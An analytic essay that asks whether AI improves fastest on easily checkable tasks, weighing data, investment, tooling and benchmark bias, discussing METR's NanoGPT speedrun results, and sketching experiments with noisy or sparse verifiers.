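AI may have improved fastest on checkable tasks for reasons other than how easy they are to check. Programming, for example, has decades of public code, discussions and corrected mistakes for models to learn from. It is also commercially valuable, and AI companies use coding tools themselves, so they have extra reasons to improve their models' coding.

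Developers' choices are harder to separate from the effect of checking. Developers may train models on programming because tests already exist, in which case easy checking leads to investment, which leads to progress. A comparison that holds investment constant would leave out this part of the effect. But if developers would have chosen programming anyway because it is profitable, investment is another possible explanation for the progress.

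Spending has also risen. Naam reports that METR estimated Anthropic's internal capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI help probably accounted for most of the acceleration, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If spending grew faster on checkable tasks than on other tasks, it would widen the performance gap between them.

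Easy checking can also improve results without any training. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify the models' work. For example, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time would succeed 83% of the time if it could check its answers and make up to five independent attempts. Without a way to check, it would stay at 30%. Checking is still central to this explanation, but the explanation doesn't support the claim that checkable tasks are easier to train on.

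Finally, progress may be visible only where someone measures it. Lee points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while people at work may not agree on whether a task was done well. If models improved equally at writing code and running meetings, benchmarks would show the improvement in coding, but the evidence for meetings would be anecdotal. The results on open-ended tasks reduce this worry, because people have looked for useful work from models on those tasks and found less of it. But those results come mainly from research inside AI organisations, which covers very little of the world's less checkable work.

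Cases in which the explanations predict different results are the most useful. The classifications in this table are rough.

| Task | Cheap to check? | Many public examples? | Valuable to AI companies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting eleven hexagons into one | Yes | No | No | AlphaEvolve optimised it. |
| Writing serving code for OpenAI | Largely | No | Yes | Agents succeeded on 25% of tasks. |
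| Designing tests of AI systems | No | Some | Yes | METR's staff found no design useful. |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | Yes | Some | Yes | The best agents gained about 1.5%. |

The hexagon result suggests that easy checking explains AI's progress better than data or commercial value does, though Google did choose to work on the problem. The serving code result suggests that information matters too.

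The last row may be a counterexample to verifier's law. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. In 82 steps, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and operating costs to try to improve on a March 2026 version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

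The speedrun has a clear score, but checking a small improvement takes more than one run. Suppose run times vary by about 1% by chance. Telling a 1% improvement from no change then takes about 16 runs of each version, and telling a 0.1% improvement takes about 1,600. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. The task was also highly optimised already, so few large improvements may have been left. The speedrun is therefore evidence against the idea that AI is already good at whatever is easy to check. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI improves on such tasks, since newer models made real gains where older ones had made none.

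### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare tasks that match in difficulty, data and investment and differ only in how much effort they take to check. The easiest way is to keep the tasks the same and change the verifier. A developer could take 5,000 programming tasks with thorough tests and train three copies of a model on them. One copy would get the tests' verdict on every attempt, another would get verdicts that are wrong 20% of the time, and the third would get a verdict on only one attempt in a hundred, as if a person had to read each answer. The developer could then use complete tests to measure how much each copy had improved.

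Kenton and colleagues similarly trained a model on mathematics problems, once with the answer key and once with a weaker model as the judge. The answer key gave better results, which supports the claim about ease of training, but the model trained with the weaker judge was less than five points behind at its best.

The speed of improvement is harder to test because it means following several generations of models. Researchers could pair tasks that are easy to check with similar ones that are harder to check, such as proving the same theorem in Lean and in prose, or fixing a bug that has a full test suite and one that doesn't. The same experts would score all the answers without knowing which model wrote them, so that measured progress didn't depend on how strict the scoring was. A task that is quick for a person may be hard for a model, so besides matching tasks by how long they take people,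 researchers could check that an older model did equally well on both kinds.

Testing whether AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check takes many tasks. Suppose a new model's success rate rises by 20 percentage points on checkable tasks and by 10 on the others. Showing that the two gains differ would take about 510 tasks of each kind, if the new model fails some tasks that the old one solved. The suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. If an expert needs an hour to score each answer, scoring both models on the 510 hard-to-check tasks would take 1,020 hours.

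Researchers would also need to know what developers spend on training for each kind of task, which companies rarely disclose. Without that information, they could measure how the rate of improvement changes when a task becomes easier to check. Suppose success on a task rises by 5 points every six months until someone builds a good verifier for it, and then by 15. Over the same periods, success on a similar task without a verifier rises by 5 points and then by 7. The verifier's estimated effect is (15 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 8 points per six months. This estimate will be too high if people tend to build verifiers for tasks that were about to become easier for AI anyway.
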